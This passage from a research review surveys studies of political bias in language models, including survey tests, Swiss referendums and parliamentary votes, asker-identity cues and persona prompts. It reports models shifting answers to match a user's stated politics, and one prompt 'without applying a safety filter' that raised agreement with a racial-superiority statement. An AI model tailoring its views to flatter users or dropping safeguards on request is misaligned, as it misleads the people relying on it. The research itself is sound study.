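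The imbalance explains the size of this artefact. In the reconstructed formula, 43 statements affect the social score, 31 in one direction and 12 in the other, a surplus of 19. Moving from one end of the answer scale to the other on a social statement changes the score by 0.47 points on average, so an extreme answer moves it about 0.235 points from the middle. Multiplying 19 by 0.235 gives about 4.5, close to the reported figure. The economic statements split nine to nine, so they cancel out.

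The direction of the artefact is less clear. Debevc and colleagues call the +4.36 an authoritarian bias, but under Törnberg and Schimmel's coding, rejecting every statement should score as libertarian. The figure is therefore best read as the size of the error that a fixed answer position can cause.

Debevc and colleagues remove this error by reversing the order of the answers and their labels and averaging the results. A model that chooses answers only by their position then scores at the centre of the compass, as does one that answers at random.

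A small model that scores near the centre may not be moderate. Debevc and colleagues checked how often a model's most probable answer pointed in the left-libertarian direction, which random answers would do 50 per cent of the time. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of their eight models, scored 50 per cent on both axes. It also picked "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on almost 80 per cent of statements, so its central position came from strong answers that cancelled out. Gemma 3 27B scored 71 per cent on the economic axis and 70 per cent on the social one. Several studies have found that larger models are further left, perhaps partly because they respond to what the statements mean.

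### A measure built from a social survey

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) argue that the Political Compass Test has little documentation, irrelevant items and loaded wording. As an alternative, they took politically relevant items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and ran both tests on 11 models.

Each statement had three versions: the original, a rewording, and one with the opposite political meaning. Faulborn and colleagues combined these with ten ways of asking and collected 88,110 answers, nearly all in free text. A trained classifier labelled each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For each side's statements, they then calculated

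B = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

where A, D and N are the numbers of answers that agree, disagree or stay neutral. The overall score is half the difference between the two sides:

bias = (B for right-wing statements − B for left-wing statements) / 2

The overall score runs from −1 for the left to +1 for the right. A model that agrees with everything gets B = 1 on both sides and an overall score of 0, regardless of how many statements each side has. A habit of agreeing therefore doesn't shift the score, as it does on the Political Compass Test.

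On this measure, no model was clearly right-wing, and the assistant models generally leaned left. The lean was often smaller than on the Political Compass Test, notably for GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 was close to the centre on both measures. The two measures also ranked the models differently. They put about 86 per cent of model pairs in the same order on the economic dimension (Kendall's tau = 0.71) and about 80 per cent on the cultural dimension (tau = 0.60).

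GPT-3.5's answers to two statements about welfare show how framing can matter. It agreed with the quiz's claim that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, and with the survey's claim that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, although many people would accept both statements.

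The new measure is also ambiguous, because neutral answers pull the score toward zero. A model that is neutral on 60 per cent of statements and takes the left-wing side on the rest scores −0.4, the same as a model that always takes a side and picks the left one 70 per cent of the time. Faulborn and colleagues also discarded about a third of the answers because the classifier was not confident enough, which may have removed many ambivalent ones. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the method is more useful today than the scores.

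### Language, wording and answer order

Debevc and colleagues measured how much each feature of a test affects the result by giving the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. They varied the language, instructions, answer labels and option order, sampling 300 configurations per condition. Language was among the most influential features. The table compares its effect with those of other things that shift scores, in points on the test's scale.

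| Source of movement | Economic axis | Social axis | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings of the question, Mistral 7B | 2.4 | 1.7 | Röttger and colleagues |
| Ten wordings of the question, GPT-3.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | Röttger and colleagues |
| Language, typical larger shifts | 0.5–0.8 | 0.5–0.8 | Debevc and colleagues |
| Always choosing the first option | 0.0 | 4.36 | Debevc and colleagues |
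| Answering at random, standard deviation | 2.0 | 1.2 | Debevc and colleagues |

The wording figures are differences between the two most distant results, so they are larger than the language figures, which describe typical shifts. A single run is weak evidence because, as the last row shows, a respondent who picks answers at random will often land two points from the centre on the economic axis. Only 18 statements determine that score, so each one affects it a lot.

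One of the prompts told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this prompt was associated with a shift of 0.6 to 3.1 points toward the authoritarian end. It also raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by more than one step on the four-step answer scale. Answers to a prompt like this reflect a model's willingness to go along with a statement as much as its political lean.

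The language of a test can shift a model's measured lean, but the shift does not necessarily reflect the politics of the people who speak that language. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* compared 14 languages and found that English answers were among the most left-libertarian, particularly in larger models. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were often closer to the centre or further right. In Turkish, the small model Aya Expanse 8B scored firmly in the authoritarian-right quadrant. Debevc and colleagues found no simple divide between widely used and less widely used languages, since Slovenian and Persian moved scores about as much as French and German. They attribute the shifts mainly to translation and to differences in how models process each language. Neither study told the models which country the user lived in, so the results cannot separate the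 effects of language from those of culture.

*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in models, lists a preference for the last answer and a preference for agreement among the known weaknesses of multiple-choice tests. The last answer in the Political Compass Test is "strongly agree", so the two preferences produce the same results unless the researcher reverses the order of the answers.

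Two common remedies have limits. Making a model always give its most probable answer removes random variation between runs, but Debevc and colleagues found that the uncertainty reappears as greater sensitivity to the prompt, so the results look steadier than they are. Other researchers let the model write before it chooses. When the Qwen models did this with their reasoning mode on, they scored 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than in multiple choice. That comparison uses only 12 matching prompts per model, but Röttger and colleagues found an economic shift in the opposite direction, so free text does not seem to push models consistently one way.

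### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss ballots

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares models' answers to a political questionnaire with their votes on real bills. This changes the task more than altering the wording or the order of the options does. The study uses Switzerland because it has plentiful records of both questionnaire answers and votes.

The questionnaire was Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application. Barmettler gave it to 66 models in German and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. For the second test, he used 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models read the short summary of each from the government's voter booklet and had to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the time in German, which left eight models. Barmettler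 compared their votes with the official recommendations of six parties.

For each model, he listed the parties from left to right and calculated the correlation between a party's position on the list and the model's agreement with it. A correlation of −1 means agreement falls steadily toward the right, and +1 means it rises steadily. The eight models averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire, the usual left-leaning pattern, and +0.34 on the referendums. On the referendums, most models were closest to The Centre or the centre-right FDP, although Claude Opus 4.6 was closest to the Green Liberals on both tests.

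Agreement fell most with the left-wing parties, by 37 percentage points for the Social Democrats and 33 for the Greens, compared with 6 for the FDP. Some decline was likely for every party because a yes-or-no vote leaves no room for partial agreement, but that cannot easily explain why agreement with the left-wing parties fell so much more. A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

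Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but reject change when a bill spells out the trade-offs. Left-wing parties propose change more often, so a model that rejects most bills will look more conservative even if it doesn't favour conservative policies. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 bills and Mistral Large on 8. Grok rejected 91 per cent of the progressive proposals and 94 per cent of the conservative ones, which looks like a general tendency to reject change.

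This account fits Grok and Mistral much better than the other six models, which voted yes between 45 and 65 per cent of the time. It also predicts more rejections when models are given more detail about costs and objections, but adding the full arguments for and against had no consistent effect on most models, and Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6 to 25 per cent. The contrast between principles and policies is also imperfect, because Smartvote includes concrete proposals such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

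Another possible explanation is that the models remember the results. GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision in 97.9 per cent of the referendums and in 92.3 per cent of the close ones, which is suspiciously accurate for a model judging only the bill. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release, but there were few of these. He also argues that remembered results could not determine which party a model agrees with. That argument is weak, because parties near the middle are usually on the winning side more often than parties at the edges, so a model that remembered the results would look centrist.

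If the trade-off explanation is right, models should also move right on concrete proposals in other countries. The nearest test is *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing parties. Rewording the instructions changed some votes by the smaller models but not the overall pattern.

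These results count against a general move to the right on real proposals, but they are not conclusive. Chen and colleagues showed the models only the part of each motion that calls for action, which may have left out the costs. They also used older and mostly small models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. A better test would give current models the same bill with and without a statement of its costs.

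The way researchers score votes can also affect how left-wing a model looks. When Chen and colleagues used the Dutch votes to place models on the Chapel Hill survey's scales, the models scored roughly 4 to 6 out of 10 on the economic axis and 5 to 6 on the social one. These positions look moderate, but the models look left-wing when the same votes are scored by agreement with parties.

In another experiment, the same team avoided the problem of unbalanced statements by keeping each motion's text fixed and changing only the party named as its source. Most models were less likely to support a motion when it was attributed to a right-wing party, and the effect was especially consistent for GPT-4o mini. Favouritism toward left-wing parties was weaker and varied more between models.

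### Direction and size

The direction of the lean is the same on most tests. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test, a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 Pew survey questions. Every model leaned left on all three. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the Political Compass Test by citing Rozado's finding that different tests generally show a lean in the same direction.

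The size of the lean depends heavily on which questions the test includes. The models Törnberg and Schimmel tested were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 per cent of all 1,540 survey questions. For the same models, the figure rose to 75 to 82 per cent on the 293 questions where the parties differ most. A percentage or a compass coordinate therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

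Comparisons between models on the same test are more reliable. Barmettler cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explains more than 90 per cent of the variation in results and the phrasing less than 2 per cent. Rankings are less reliable across different tests, as the comparison with the World Values Survey showed.

The Swiss referendums remain the main exception to the left lean. They cover one country and eight models, and the parliamentary motions show a left lean, so the referendum results are a better reason to test models on concrete decisions than to dismiss the lean. Almost none of these tests identify the person asking, and a model's guess about who that is can influence its answer.

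## How do answers change when the asker states a political identity?

One sentence about the asker can change which party's voters a model's answers resemble. Models that lean left by default mostly answer like Republicans when the asker claims to be a conservative Republican, but their answers change much less when the asker claims to be a progressive Democrat. Researchers disagree about what this implies for the default lean. Studies in which users argue their case over several turns have found other patterns, including some that favour left-leaning users.

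### Six models and six askers

Törnberg and Schimmel ran the central experiment in April 2026 on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They first measured the models' default lean on the Political Compass Test, the Pew typology quiz and the Pew poll questions. They then repeated the test, the quiz and the 500 poll questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans, changing only who the asker claimed to be. The two stages produced 30,990 responses.

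All conditions used the same questions and answer options. In the default condition, the question appeared alone, as in most audits. In the two main alternatives, it followed the sentence "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "conservative Republican". Three weaker cues identified the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, a researcher at the Center for American Progress (a progressive think tank) or a researcher at the Heritage Foundation (a conservative one).

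| Asker | Partisan poll questions answered closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models switched from answering mostly like Democrats to answering mostly like Republicans when the asker said they were conservative. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47. Four other models also crossed the centre, while GPT-4o stayed on the left, at −0.50.

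When the asker was introduced as a university researcher, each model's share changed by at most five points, so the models were not reacting to just any introduction. The think-tank cues produced the same asymmetry as the party labels, but more weakly.

### Eight to one or three to one

Models' answers moved about eight times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one. The conservative cue brought answers closer to those of Republican respondents by 0.081 on average, and the progressive cue brought them closer to those of Democratic respondents by 0.010. Both figures are changes in the Wasserstein distance between a model's answers and the respondents' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

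In percentage points the ratio is much smaller, roughly three to one. The share of questions answered closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 points for the conservative asker and rose by 10 to 17 for the progressive one. The ratio is larger, about 13 to one, if both shifts are measured by distance from Democrats (0.147 and 0.011). When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the leftward shift rounded to 0.000, which leaves no meaningful ratio. The rightward shift was larger in all six models, so the direction of the asymmetry is much more certain than its size.

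The distance measure is also poor at detecting a move to the left. In the main experiment each model gave one letter per question, which cannot match the spread of answers in a group whose members disagree. A model that already gives the typical Democrat's answer cannot get any closer to Democrats, and its distance from them can grow if a progressive asker pushes it further left. On the 30 most partisan questions, GPT-5's distance from Democrats rose from 0.172 to 0.186 under the progressive cue. Progressives are presumably to the left of the average Democrat, so a comparison with all Democrats probably understates how far the models moved.

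The conservative cue may also have caused some overshoot. It moved answers 0.147 away from Democrats but only 0.081 closer to Republicans, probably because models went past the typical Republican on some questions.

### An imagined researcher

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that a bare survey question already implies a particular asker. To test this, they took the 30 most partisan questions and had each model name the answer the asker wanted to hear, then give its own. With no introduction, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75 per cent of the time and the Republicans' 11 per cent. They named the Democrats' option 87 per cent of the time for the progressive asker and 19 per cent for the conservative one. When the models were separately asked to describe who was probably asking, about 94 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and most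 gave the multiple-choice format as the reason.

On this reading, audits of political lean partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit an imagined researcher who expects left-leaning ones, and stating a progressive identity changes little because the model has already adjusted to someone similar. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default lean might remain under a truly neutral prompt, if one could be written, and they do not conclude that it is only an artefact.

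An earlier study of ChatGPT, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), fits this account. It used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to supply statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers varied with the user's apparent politics, and ChatGPT's answers without any user information most resembled those it gave left-leaning users. However, a model with a left lean of its own would also produce this resemblance.

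Other results from Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the imagined researcher explains only a small part of the lean. On a scale where 1 is very liberal, 4 is the centre and 7 is very conservative, the models rated the unknown asker's ideology at 3.9 on average. Someone so close to the centre has no obvious reason to want Democratic answers. The models may have given their own choice as the asker's preferred answer, although their answers for the conservative asker show that they can distinguish the two when given more information about the asker.

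Replacing the researcher with another asker tests more directly whether the default lean is mostly a response to an imagined academic. If it were, a retiree with a mailed survey should have removed a good deal of the lean. On the same 30 questions, the retiree moved answers only 0.032 away from Democrats, and an asker who claimed to be "an ordinary American answering a survey" moved them 0.035. A student made almost no difference, while the conservative Republican moved them 0.47. The models might have assumed that the retiree, the ordinary American and the student also wanted left-leaning answers, but the expected-answer probe did not test this.

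### Ceilings and soft instructions

A ceiling effect could produce the asymmetry even if models don't assume that a researcher is asking. A model whose answers are closer to Democrats' on 73 per cent of questions can move at most 27 points further toward Democrats, but 73 points toward Republicans. Using the midpoints of the published ranges, models moved a little over half of the available distance for the progressive asker and about three-fifths for the conservative asker. Most of the directional asymmetry disappears when shifts are measured this way.

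Törnberg and Schimmel agree that a ceiling fits their data, and they argue against the alternative explanation that training has taught models to resist conservative cues. The further left a model leaned by default, the further right it tended to move for the conservative asker, with a correlation of +0.80. A model with firm left-wing commitments should have moved less, so they treat the correlation as a sign of accommodation.

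This correlation is weak support for accommodation, partly because it is to some extent built in. If L is how far left a model starts and R is how far right it ends, its shift is L + R, so the starting point is part of both quantities in the correlation. When L and R are unrelated, the expected correlation is

r = SD(L) / √(SD(L)² + SD(R)²)

where SD is the standard deviation across models. If every model ended in the same place, SD(R) would be zero and the correlation would be exactly 1, whatever had caused the movement. If the end points were as spread out as the starting points, it would be 0.71. The published distances for the 30 most partisan questions give about 0.57. The correlation also rests on only six models, so the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.98.

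The conservative cue may also work partly as an instruction. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models expected a Democratic answer even when the prompt contained nothing resembling an instruction. They add that models with strong commitments would resist an instruction, which is contrary to the +0.80 correlation. Neither reply rules this out. The first shows how models interpret the default prompt, not the conservative cue. The second assumes that a left-leaning model would resist the instruction, but a model that follows instructions would also shift further if it started further left.

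The think-tank cues are better evidence against a pure instruction effect. A sentence such as "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes" contains no instruction about how to answer, yet it moved the models' answers to the right. It moved them less than the party label did, which is consistent with the label working partly as an instruction.

### Labels, opinions and loaded words

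In the closest parallel, a Brazilian study titled *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) had 21 models rate 56 pairs of opposing political statements, with the user described as left-wing, as right-wing or not at all. They scored each model from −4 (left) to +4 (right) and measured how far each description shifted its score from the one it got with no description. All but one model leaned left by default. Every model moved right when the user was described as right-wing, and most crossed the centre.

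Most of the 21 models also moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones. One exception was Grok 4.1 Fast, the only model that started on the right. It moved further left, as a ceiling effect would predict, because it had more room in that direction. Another was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started on the left and had moved mainly rightward in the American experiment, so a single model's asymmetry can evidently depend on the questions. Soares and colleagues also warn that their right-wing statements may have been harder to endorse than their left-wing ones, which would exaggerate both the default lean and the swing to the right.

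Newer models still respond to such cues. *Framing the Narrative* put a short biography before each survey question, which began with a line such as "I am a Black man in my 40s" and then gave the user's education and ideology. On a five-point scale, the difference between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, with GPT-6 Luna at 0.68. Each gap combines movement in both directions, so it doesn't show whether a model moved further for one side than the other. Race, gender, age and education had little effect once the user's ideology was known.

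The same researchers found that users can reveal their politics through word choice, such as writing "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". Changing only such terms between two versions of a question reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2 per cent for the three commercial models. For loaded terms and loaded premises combined, wording from the broadly liberal side moved answers 0.74 points from the survey baseline, and wording from the other side moved them 0.23 points.

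That is the reverse of the asymmetry for stated identities, and a ceiling effect cannot explain it. The baseline may be part of the reason, because it came from survey questions that the loaded questions did not reword. For example, one liberal premise in the multiple-choice format was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits. A model may agree with that as a factual claim without shifting its answers on immigration policy.

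A political label and a political opinion also affect models differently. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* tested 13 models by having them comment on invented news events. In one condition, the prompt described the user as belonging to one of nine groups in Pew's political typology. In another, the user argued for one side without revealing any identity. Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the researchers measured how far each score moved from that of a comment written with neither cue.

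All 13 models shifted toward the side they associated with the label, but the models that responded most to labels tended to respond least to users' stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B's comments differed by 4.6 points between right-wing and left-wing labels, and by 10.3 points between right-wing and left-wing opinions. Kimi K2.5's comments differed by 15.8 points between labels but moved away from the user's stated opinion. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi's comment shifted 6.9 points to the right. A test that uses only labels, such as Törnberg and Schimmel's, may therefore miss models that accommodate opinions.

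Models did not always shift their answers more for groups further to the right. Six of the 13 shifted less for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", the group furthest to the right, than for "Committed Conservatives". The researchers noticed that these six tended to write about Faith and Flag Conservatives from the outside, in a detached, analytical tone.

The changes in free text can also be subtle. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers a question about health care with and without a statement such as "I am a Republican" in the prompt. The answers had similar content but differed in order, emphasis and wording. Rating such answers on a five-point scale might show a clear shift or no shift.

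### Users who explain their views

Few people begin a conversation by naming their party. Timoneda (2026) scripted 7,500 conversations for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* in which users first chatted about an issue and gave their opinion of it. In the abortion conversations, the user then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and counted any reply without a position as a refusal.

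| System | Refusals | Lowest average for any user group | Highest average for any user group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

GPT-5.5's results are the easiest to interpret because it rarely refused. From a default score of 6.79, it moved up 1.61 points for strongly liberal users and down 1.97 for strongly conservative ones. These shifts were nearly equal in size, unlike those of the models in the party-label experiment. However, if the liberals' own position was 10 and the conservatives' was 0, GPT-5.5 finished 1.60 points from the liberals and 4.82 from the conservatives. It would then have covered half the distance from its default to the liberal position and 29 per cent of the distance to the conservative one.

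The other systems differed in both what they said and whom they answered. Gemma 4 refused every abortion question. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users but in 3 per cent of those to everyone else. GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives slightly more often than liberals. An average that leaves out refusals would hide these differences, and one that counts refusals as neutral would make most systems look centrist.

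Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives on abortion, although Grok 3 had accommodated liberals too. Timoneda ran the same script on Grok 3 five months earlier, and the answers that took a side averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 gave liberals answers near or slightly below the midpoint, so an asymmetry measured on one release may not hold for the next.

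How far the systems moved toward the user also depended on the topic. All six, including those that refused to discuss abortion, moved toward the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change, four of them gave committed sceptics and committed believers nearly identical answers, all close to the scientific consensus. On a scale where 10 is the consensus, Grok 4.3 fell from 9.64 by default to 6.78 for strong sceptics. Gemma kept to the consensus when it answered sceptics, but it took a position only about half the time. A user's politics therefore seems to matter less on topics where most models treat one answer as established.

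The clearest result in the opposite direction comes from a study of simulated debates, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users argue with three Qwen models and one Llama model for five turns, and recorded how often the model accepted or reinforced the user's argument. To separate the effect of the user's politics from the effect of the position, they had left-wing and right-wing users defend the same side of each question. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state.

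After adjusting for other differences, the models accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than right-wing users' arguments. When left-wing users argued for a conservative position, the models accepted it in 37.0 per cent of final answers, compared with 10.8 per cent when radical right users did. Models that began on the opposite side from the user were also 9.4 points more likely to change sides for a left-wing user than for a right-wing one. Since changing sides is a form of movement, the conflict with the party-label experiment is not only due to one study measuring movement and the other measuring agreement.

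Part of the explanation may be that Törnberg and Schimmel changed a label and supplied no arguments, while Elbouanani and colleagues changed the reasons for a position. The models in the second experiment may therefore have been responding more to the values in an argument than to the person making it. A model can give a conservative asker the conservative option on a survey and still not be persuaded by an appeal to state overreach in a debate.

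A tendency to adapt to whoever is speaking does not explain the debate results well. Elbouanani and colleagues also gave the models real exchanges from the website Debate.org, with both opponents in the same conversation. The models preferred the left-wing participant in 61 per cent of eligible comparisons and the right-wing participant in 33 per cent. Their choices of winner matched those of the human voters only slightly more often than chance. Left-wing participants may have argued for positions the models already favoured, so the simulated debates with fixed positions are the stronger test.

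## Do persona prompts take models as far right as left?

Telling a model to answer as a right-wing character usually moves its answers further than telling it to answer as a left-wing one. Törnberg and Schimmel found the same pattern when only the asker's party changed. Yet several studies find that models finish further from right-wing targets than from left-wing ones. Both results can hold because a model that starts on the left has further to go to reach the right, so its answers can move more and still finish further from the target. This explains nearly all of the conflict on economic questions. It explains less on social questions, where authoritarian personas in one large test moved answers further than the opposing personas did and also brought them closer to their target.

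### Two labels and 200,000 characters

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* reports the largest experiment on displacement. It used 200,000 short character sketches from PersonaHub, a collection of machine-written personas. The personas include a historian from Ankara who specialises in Turkish journalism and a farmer who supplies a fast-food chain. Seven openly available models completed the Political Compass Test as each character, then again with "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to the sketch. The table gives the average change in a character's scores when the label was added, on axes from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian).

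| Model | Economic shift, right-authoritarian label | Economic shift, left-libertarian label | Social shift, right-authoritarian label | Social shift, left-libertarian label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +0.68 | +2.66 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | −0.74 | +3.71 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +2.83 | +1.36 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.12 | +1.83 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | −1.02 | +7.18 | −1.90 |
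| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | −0.90 | +6.87 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | −1.77 | +6.88 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes, and it produced a larger shift than the left-libertarian label in 13 of the 14 comparisons. It moved the three largest models about three to six times as far as the left-libertarian label did.

A ceiling effect probably accounts for part of this. If R and L are the sizes of the rightward and leftward shifts, a model covers the same share of the available room on both sides only if it starts at

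start = −10 × (R − L) / (R + L)

For the three largest models, that works out at between −5.2 and −7.0 on the economic axis and between −4.9 and −5.8 on the social one. The chat models in Rozado's tests averaged −3.69 and −4.19 respectively. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but it suggests that a lack of room on the left is not the whole explanation.

The labels themselves may explain much of the remaining difference. "Left-libertarian" covers a quarter of the political compass, and most characters were already in that quarter before the researchers added the label. A model that leaves such a character where it was has arguably followed the instruction. The right-authoritarian label, by contrast, requires most characters to cross both axes. Because the labels don't specify a point within each quarter, the experiment can measure how far characters move but not whether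 they reach a target.

The smaller models' results are harder to interpret. Three of the four moved right economically under the left-libertarian label, and Qwen2.5 7B moved further right under that label than under the right-authoritarian one. This may be because "libertarian" suggests free markets to American readers, and small models respond more to that word than to "left".

The leftward results are also fragile. An earlier paper by the same team, *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024), tested the same four models with characters from the same collection. In that paper, the left-libertarian label shifted all four models on the economic axis in the opposite direction from the newer experiment. Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B moved about two points left, further than they moved right under the right-authoritarian label.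 The newer experiment uses cleaned-up character sketches and restricts the output to the four permitted answers, but nobody has isolated the change that reversed the results. The shifts under the right-authoritarian label had the same direction in both experiments, so they are the more dependable half of the finding.

Rewording the task without any label moved the models' average positions by 0.1 to 0.5 points on the economic axis, and moved Mistral 7B by 1.5 points on the social axis. The three largest models' leftward shifts are well above the shifts that rewording caused in those models, but Mistral's libertarian shift of 1.25 points is smaller than the 1.5 points from rewording.

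The researchers also ran GPT-5.1 on 100 of the characters, and the right-authoritarian label again produced the visibly larger shift. That sample is too small to say much about commercial models in general.

A character can shift a model's answers even without a political label. In the same study, business characters moved answers to the economic right and history characters moved them to the left. Most of the difference came from a few statements, such as those about regulating companies and selling drinking water. Some character sketches mention politics, so occupation may not be the only cause.

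### Distance moved and distance left

Bućan and colleagues measured both displacement and attainment in May 2026. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Their 12 personas cover four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three strengths each. Every model answered 70 items ten times as each persona and ten times with no persona, giving 63,700 responses.

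The persona explained about 88 per cent of the variation in economic scores and 93 per cent in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3 per cent. The persona figures are high partly because the personas span the political spectrum. The model figure is more informative, because a model whose scores stayed the same across personas would have raised it. A politically neutral persona of 228 words moved DeepSeek by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four strongest political personas, so the length of the prompts wasn't the cause of the shifts.

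The next table shows results for the strongest persona in each direction, averaged over the seven models. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 is the left-wing or progressive end.

| Persona | Displacement | Distance left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |
| Libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |

On the economic axis, models moved 14 points further for the right-wing persona than for the left-wing one, but stopped almost 4 points further from the target. Bućan and colleagues give a geometric explanation, which is that the models started left of centre. Only Grok 4.3 started slightly right of centre, at 45.8.

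The published numbers support this explanation. Displacement here is the straight-line distance a model moved on the plane formed by both axes, so its movement along the economic axis alone cannot have been larger. The average starting point must therefore have been between 54 and 63. From anywhere in that range, models covered 78 to 83 per cent of the available room in both directions, so the economic asymmetry nearly disappears when movement is measured as a share of that room.

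On the social axis, all seven models start on the progressive side, so the libertarian persona has less distance to cover and should finish closer to its target. Instead, it finished about 10 points further from its target than the authoritarian persona did. Attainment therefore favours the left only on the economic axis. The same calculation puts the average social starting point between 50 and 66. From there, models covered about two-thirds to three-quarters of the available distance toward the traditional end, but less than half toward the progressive end.

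Part of the problem is that the personas don't match the axis being measured. The questionnaire has one axis for liberty versus state authority and another for progress versus tradition, and the figures in the table use the second. A person who wants a weak state can still hold traditional views, so there is little reason to expect a libertarian persona to make a model's answers more progressive.

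On the state-authority axis, where 0 is the authority end and 100 is the liberty end, models started at about 56. The authoritarian persona lowered their score by 49.9 points, to about 6, and the libertarian persona raised it by 29.3 points, to about 85. These shifts covered 89 per cent of the distance to the authority end and 67 per cent of the distance to the liberty end. The gap is smaller than before, but it remains even though the models started close to the middle.

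Bućan and colleagues describe this as a difference in magnitude, not compliance, because every persona moved answers in the requested direction. That gives too much weight to the geometric account, since models can move in the requested direction on both sides and still comply more fully on one. The personas could also differ in strength. All 12 follow the same template, but nothing establishes that the hardline authoritarian is exactly as extreme as the radical libertarian. The results do rule out a general refusal to express authoritarian views, at least for these seven models and this format.

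The models also responded more similarly to the right-wing and authoritarian personas than to the left-wing and libertarian ones. Bućan and colleagues measured how far each persona shifted a model's answer to each item, then correlated these shifts between every pair of models. The average rank correlation was 0.81 for the economic right and 0.79 for authoritarians, compared with 0.73 for the economic left and 0.66 for libertarians. Models from seven companies may portray the right more uniformly. But the right-wing and authoritarian personas also produced larger shifts, which are easier to distinguish from random variation, and this would raise their correlations too.

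### Radical prompts and forced answers

A more extreme persona doesn't always have a stronger effect. Five of the seven models scored less far left economically with the most radical left-wing persona, which treats all wealth as theft, than with the persona one step milder. When the social axis is included, the count falls to three (Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok), because Kimi and Qwen kept moving on that axis while their economic scores became less left-wing.

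Models picked the neutral option for 1.9 per cent of items under the radical persona, compared with 37.9 per cent with no persona, so hedging does not explain the retreat. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safety training may limit extreme answers, or that extra pressure has little effect once a model is near a position it already favours. They also do not rule out a fault in the prompt or the questionnaire. For example, a revolutionary might reject a modest regulation as a half-measure, and the questionnaire would score that answer as a move to the right.

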